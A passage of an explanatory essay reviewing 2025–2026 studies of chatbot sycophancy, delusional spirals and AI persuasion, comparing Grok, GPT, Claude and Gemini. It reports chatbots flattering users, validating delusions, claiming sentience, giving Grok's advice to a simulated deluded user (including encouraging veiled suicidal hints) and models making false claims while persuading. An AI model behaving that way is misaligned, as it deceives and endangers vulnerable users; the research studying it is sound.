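Each reply multiplies or divides her odds in favour of the falsehood by 60/40, or 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, which she reaches once she has heard twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it. A lead of eleven gives odds of about 86 to 1, and a lead of twelve gives about 130 to 1.

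With an honest chatbot, the chance of such a lead is under 1%, because most of the facts point towards the truth. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens in half of all conversations. Her first opinion is equally likely to be true or false, and the chatbot supports it either way, which makes her more likely to repeat it. If her first opinion happens to be true, she becomes just as sure of it, again because the chatbot agreed with her.

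Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were more common than with an honest chatbot. They cite a rough estimate that 50 to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. They also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer, so the sycophantic chatbot's agreement did harm beyond that of false facts alone.

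They then tested two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. That reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose whichever true fact suited her. For example, a chatbot could tell someone who fears vaccines about a real allergic reaction every day and never mention the millions of people who had only a sore arm.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knew how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but had to estimate how often it was flattering her as the conversation went on. She spiralled much less often. A chatbot that flattered her in 10 to 50% of its replies still caused more spirals than an honest one, but above 50% the flattery became so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled her more often than the lying one had, presumably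 because well-chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery than lies.

The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. The high rates come from the user who calculates perfectly but wrongly believes that the chatbot is honest, the same mistake made by the man who doubled his odds. The warned user understands the chatbot correctly, which limits how often she can go badly wrong. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 100. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter when so many people use chatbots, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

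The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. A friend who disagreed with her would slow the spiral, which is one reason to worry about people who stop seeing their friends. But the model may overestimate people's resistance to flattery, because its simulated user discounts any flattery she detects. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of flattering them, and who kept spiralling anyway.

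### Five chatbots and a man called Lee

One of Nicholls's team tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.0 Instant, by playing "Lee", an invented man who is depressed, withdrawn and increasingly sure that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of the 116-turn conversation, ChatGPT had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

The team then gave this history to five models as though each had written the chatbot's half itself, and added a new message from Lee. In one message he proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he says that his reflection is an evil being. Each model answered twelve messages three times, once with no history, once with the first 50 turns and once with all 116. It answered four more messages with the full history only. People who did not know which model had written each reply scored 195 of the 200 replies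 from 0 to 3 for several kinds of behaviour.

The risk score averages the ratings for four bad behaviours: validating the delusion, elaborating on it, giving advice on acting on it, and making misleading claims about AI, such as that it is conscious. The safety score averages the ratings for four good ones: challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help and calming things down.

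| Model | Risk (0–3) | Safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (OpenAI) | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2 became safer because it treated Lee's earlier messages as signs of risk. Claude often stopped the conversation, told him it had helped build the fantasy and urged him to call someone. A person in Lee's state may accept this more easily than a sudden change of tone, but only research with real patients could show whether that is true.

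In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) ran a slower test that did not include Grok. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless man who slides into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to treat his messages as signs of illness on days 5 and 6. GPT-4o took until day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. It comforted him and kept talking, which is worrying if the chatbot has become part of the delusion.

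### How Grok did

In its story on Musk's remark, Red Star News said researchers had found that Grok strongly validated delusional statements and built on them. The wording matches the conclusions of Nicholls and colleagues, who tested Grok 4.1 Fast on 16 December 2025, four weeks after the model's release.

Grok averaged 2.49 out of 3 for validating a delusion, 2.08 for elaborating on it and 1.95 for giving advice on acting on it. It had the highest risk score and the lowest safety score of the five models tested. Its difference from Gemini and GPT-4o was small enough to be chance, but the gap between those three and the two safer models was too large to be chance.

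Even with no conversation history, Grok's replies to Lee scored 1.65 for risk, about twice as high as GPT-4o's or Gemini's. When he wrote that his reflection was an evil being, Grok told him it was a haunting and instructed him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. When he proposed cutting off his family to concentrate on his mission, it gave him instructions that included changing his phone number and, if necessary, moving house.

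The worst reply came after the full history, when Lee hinted at suicide in metaphors and Grok encouraged him. The researchers generated five more replies to the same message. Four were similarly encouraging and one hedged.

Grok responded sensibly to some first messages. It advised Lee against stopping his medication without supervision, and when he declared his love, it told him it had no emotions. But when the researchers rewrote the declaration so that Lee called Grok "Anima" and mentioned their shared discoveries, Grok said it loved him back.

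Nicholls and colleagues think Grok was treating Lee's messages as invitations to write fiction together. It answered ghost stories and science fiction in kind. In the notes it generated before replying, it sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. This explanation is plausible and alarming, because a man who believes he lives in a simulation will naturally talk like a character in a story about one.

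xAI has promoted Grok as uncensored. Nicholls and colleagues accuse the company of failing to adapt to a danger that was already well documented, and cite reports in which former employees say its leaders equate safety with censorship. Neither their paper nor 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* includes a reply from xAI. The company had published a relevant figure of its own, however. Its model card for Grok 4.1, a technical summary from November 2025, gave a sycophancy rate of roughly 20% on one test, up from 7% for Grok 4.

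Nicholls told 404 Media that AI companies are under pressure to release models quickly and not all make time for this kind of testing. He said features that make a chatbot feel more intimate keep people using it, but could also make them trust it more when it is wrong.

### A newer Grok and its rivals

*DelusionEval*, published by Moore, Mock and colleagues in August 2026, tested a later version, Grok 4.20. It used real conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers split these into 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages. After each user message, a newer model wrote its own reply, and another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour.

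| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Helped with violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 14.6% | 28.0% |

Grok endorsed delusions about fifty times as often as GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, endorsed them almost as often as Grok, at 61.9%. Grok was also the model most likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, which it did in 66.2% of the replies judged for that behaviour. But it discouraged self-harm as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and discouraged violence slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7.

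The researchers picked these conversations because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so 62.3% doesn't represent the rate an ordinary Grok user would see. This test and the one with Lee also measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether Grok improved between versions.

The judge was an OpenAI model, which might have biased the results in favour of OpenAI's models. The judging method agreed with people about 78% of the time, so there could be many errors, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference between 1.2% and 62.3%.

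Even GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies in which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to contradict the test with Lee, where GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew. The results may differ only because the models and conversations were different. It is also possible that the first few dozen messages help a model detect that someone is ill, while the next few hundred make it more likely to go along with what the person says.

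Companies might be able to reduce the problem by alerting the chatbot when a user seems delusional. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated users modelled on people who post on Reddit. Some of the chatbots received a score showing how delusional the user's latest post was, and this weakened the spiral. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a second AI system that reads the whole conversation, judges whether the user seems to hold a delusion, and tells the chatbot how to respond. Grok might have done better with Lee if it had asked whether he was writing a story. But someone who is certain that he lives in a simulation would say no and expect Grok to keep helping.

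### The limits of simulated users

Tests with imaginary users like Lee show what chatbots say to deluded people, but not how the replies affect them. They can't show whether a real person would stop taking his medication, or lose interest and end the conversation. In Sterna's test, the man's message on day 20 is the same whatever the chatbot told him on day 19, so the test can't show whether a good reply would help.

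The shared history is also artificial, because GPT-5.0 Instant wrote the chatbot's half of Lee's conversation and the five models had to continue it. If each model had been used from the start, the conversation might never have got that far with Claude and might have got there sooner with Grok. Moore and colleagues used real people's words, but their test has the same limitation, because none of those people ever saw the new replies.

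Researchers also usually reach the models through an API, a connection meant for programmers, whereas most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing the user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred users to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, but the difference was smaller. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

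Nicholls and colleagues tested Grok through an API, without the standing instructions that a company can add in its own app. Grok on X could therefore be safer or more dangerous than the version in the study. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test the X version, and their ChatGPT results don't show which is more likely.

A test in which every user is deluded also can't count false alarms, so a chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor could get an excellent score. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the man in Sterna's script as ill on the third day, when he had reported only mild oddities, and immediately advised him to stop using the chatbot. The researchers count that as a failure too. A novelist who wants help with a story about a haunted mirror might much prefer Grok to Haiku. A fairer test would also include novelists, philosophers and people who are merely tired, and would lower a chatbot's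 score for treating any of them as ill.

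## Whether AI can talk people into new beliefs

On the night of 18 to 19 October 2026, eight days after X Takeover, Musk posted on X that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he neither defined "one-shotted" nor gave an example. The term comes from video games, where it means finishing someone with a single hit and no chance to recover, according to Mark's *Elon Musk says many people are going to get one-shotted* (2026). Applied to persuasion, it suggests that a single conversation with an AI gives someone a new belief they never abandon.

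A sycophantic chatbot strengthens a view the user already holds, whereas Musk's machines would have to persuade people of views they didn't hold, or even opposed. To test whether AI can do this, researchers choose a statement, ask people to rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100, have an AI argue for it, and ask for the rating again. A control group doesn't get the argument, and the difference between the groups measures how much the AI changed people's views.

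### How far people moved

The largest test of this kind appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The AI versions the researchers tested moved people by an average of 9.4 points, so someone who would otherwise have rated a policy at a neutral 50 rated it at about 59. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points, and Musk's Grok 3 by about 9. The researchers estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

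Opinions about politicians can be harder to shift. In a study that Nature published the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements. A chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opponents was about 10 points. The effect was presumably smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump.

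David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. He added, in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that stated intentions are not the same as actual votes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the ten policy issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The people on the other end of the conversations did not know whether they were typing to a human.

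| Persuader | Average movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching gave the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It helped only slightly, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

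These comparisons are fairer than the one in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), where chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a human advocate. The advocate appeared in a video lasting at most a minute and couldn't respond to viewers.

### Why it works

In the 2025 experiments, AI models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, the models moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the AI personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

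Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the best predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. A propagandist therefore wouldn't need access to the best AI, or permission from the company that made it.

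The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the AI's advantage over people. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write at a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits also changed how long people waited and how much they read, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the claims. But people's ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

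The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, 81% of them were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce more errors. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Rand suspects that a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of real ones.

Lying doesn't seem to help in itself, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. In the 2026 experiments, listeners whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that the partner was making things up.

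In the voter study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Rand thinks the models were copying a similar imbalance in the online text they were trained on.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could not change such believers' minds.

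Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the test on 2,193 Americans in *Just the Facts*. Each participant named a theory they believed and explained why, and the AI then argued against it. In the first of two experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second, which used a newer model, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs.

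The researchers then changed one part of the treatment at a time. Shorter replies worked about as well, and so did presenting the exchange as a debate. A single tailored message kept most of the effect. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Waldron reports that the same group had already found that the arguments worked even when people thought they came from a human expert, so deference to a machine can't be the main reason they worked.

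Musk is aware of the danger, but that may offer him little protection. Some participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points, not reliably less than the 10.9-point fall without the warning. Telling people that the chatbot is politically biased may protect them better, judging by *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which tested ChatGPT on misconceptions about economics.

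These results are encouraging only when the AI argues for the truth. Costello and others reported in a separate 2026 paper that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Far short of a conversion

The average conspiracy believer in the newer experiment started about 80% sure of the theory and ended about 66% sure. That is a large change for one conversation, but someone who is 66% sure still thinks the theory is probably true.

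An average fall of 14.6 points could mean that everyone became a little less sure, or that 18 people in 100 dropped from 80 to zero while the other 82 didn't move. The actual result was between these extremes. Of those who started on the believing side of the scale, 23% finished on the disbelieving side. Among people who opposed a policy in the 2026 political experiments, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. Some of these people may have changed their minds completely, but the count also includes anyone who moved from 45 to 55.

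Most of the political effect also wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Someone who had really adopted a new belief would presumably act differently too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots can get people to take actions such as signing petitions, but that the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but among the worst ways to get signatures.

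For charity, facts about what a donation would achieve worked better. People who heard them from an AI gave Save the Children 21p more out of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else, while professional canvassers raised an extra 7p. About four and a half months later, neither effect showed up when people were asked for money again. Giving away part of a bonus is also a much smaller commitment than changing your vote or your religion.

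### Whether stronger models could go much further

Musk was making a prediction, so results from today's models can't settle whether he is right. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could soon become substantially more persuasive than any human. Linch imagines an AI better at politics than Bill Clinton, or better at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier under Mao, rather than one that relies on hypnosis or a magic sentence.

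Such people build relationships over years and change what people expect each other to do, rather than relying on one clever argument. A general who would never join a coup alone might join if he believed all the others had. Researchers can't measure that kind of influence in a 14-minute text conversation with a stranger, so the experiments may greatly understate what a capable AI could do with more time and more people.

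*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong link between a model's general ability and its success in changing people's opinions. The 2025 study used a fairly crude training method that only picked the best of a handful of replies. A company that trained a model for persuasion from the start might do much better.

One argument for a plateau is that larger models have been only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. At that rate, doubling GPT-4o's effect through size alone would take about 25 million times as much computing power, which nobody is likely to attempt. Better training could achieve the same gain with less computing power. GPT-4o was already more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which were probably much larger.

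Adding more facts should have diminishing returns as well. Going from about 12 claims to 37 added roughly 4 points. If tripling the number again added another 4, the AI would need more than 110 claims, which would take nearly 6,000 words at its usual length per claim. Few people would read that much from a chatbot trying to change their view of housing policy. The participants were paid, and both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that many people would choose to have such long political conversations in ordinary life.

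Linch concedes that the laboratory results have had little effect on the real world so far. If AI were already far more persuasive than professionals, sales and marketing firms should be adopting it as eagerly as software companies have, and as far as he can tell they aren't. He also says he now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do AI research by itself.

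I find the plateau argument convincing for a single conversation. Models became far better at mathematics and programming between the two sets of political experiments, yet the persuasive effect rose only from about 12 points for the best model in the first set to 13 or 14 in the second. The comparison is rough, because the issues differed and both sets included a version of GPT-4o. Still, such a small rise doesn't suggest that models are getting close to converting people in one conversation.

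The argument applies much less to an AI that someone talks to every day. If each conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, about 26 conversations would take a person from undecided to certain. Many people have that many conversations with a chatbot in a month. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the effects add up. People might equally get bored or start arguing back.
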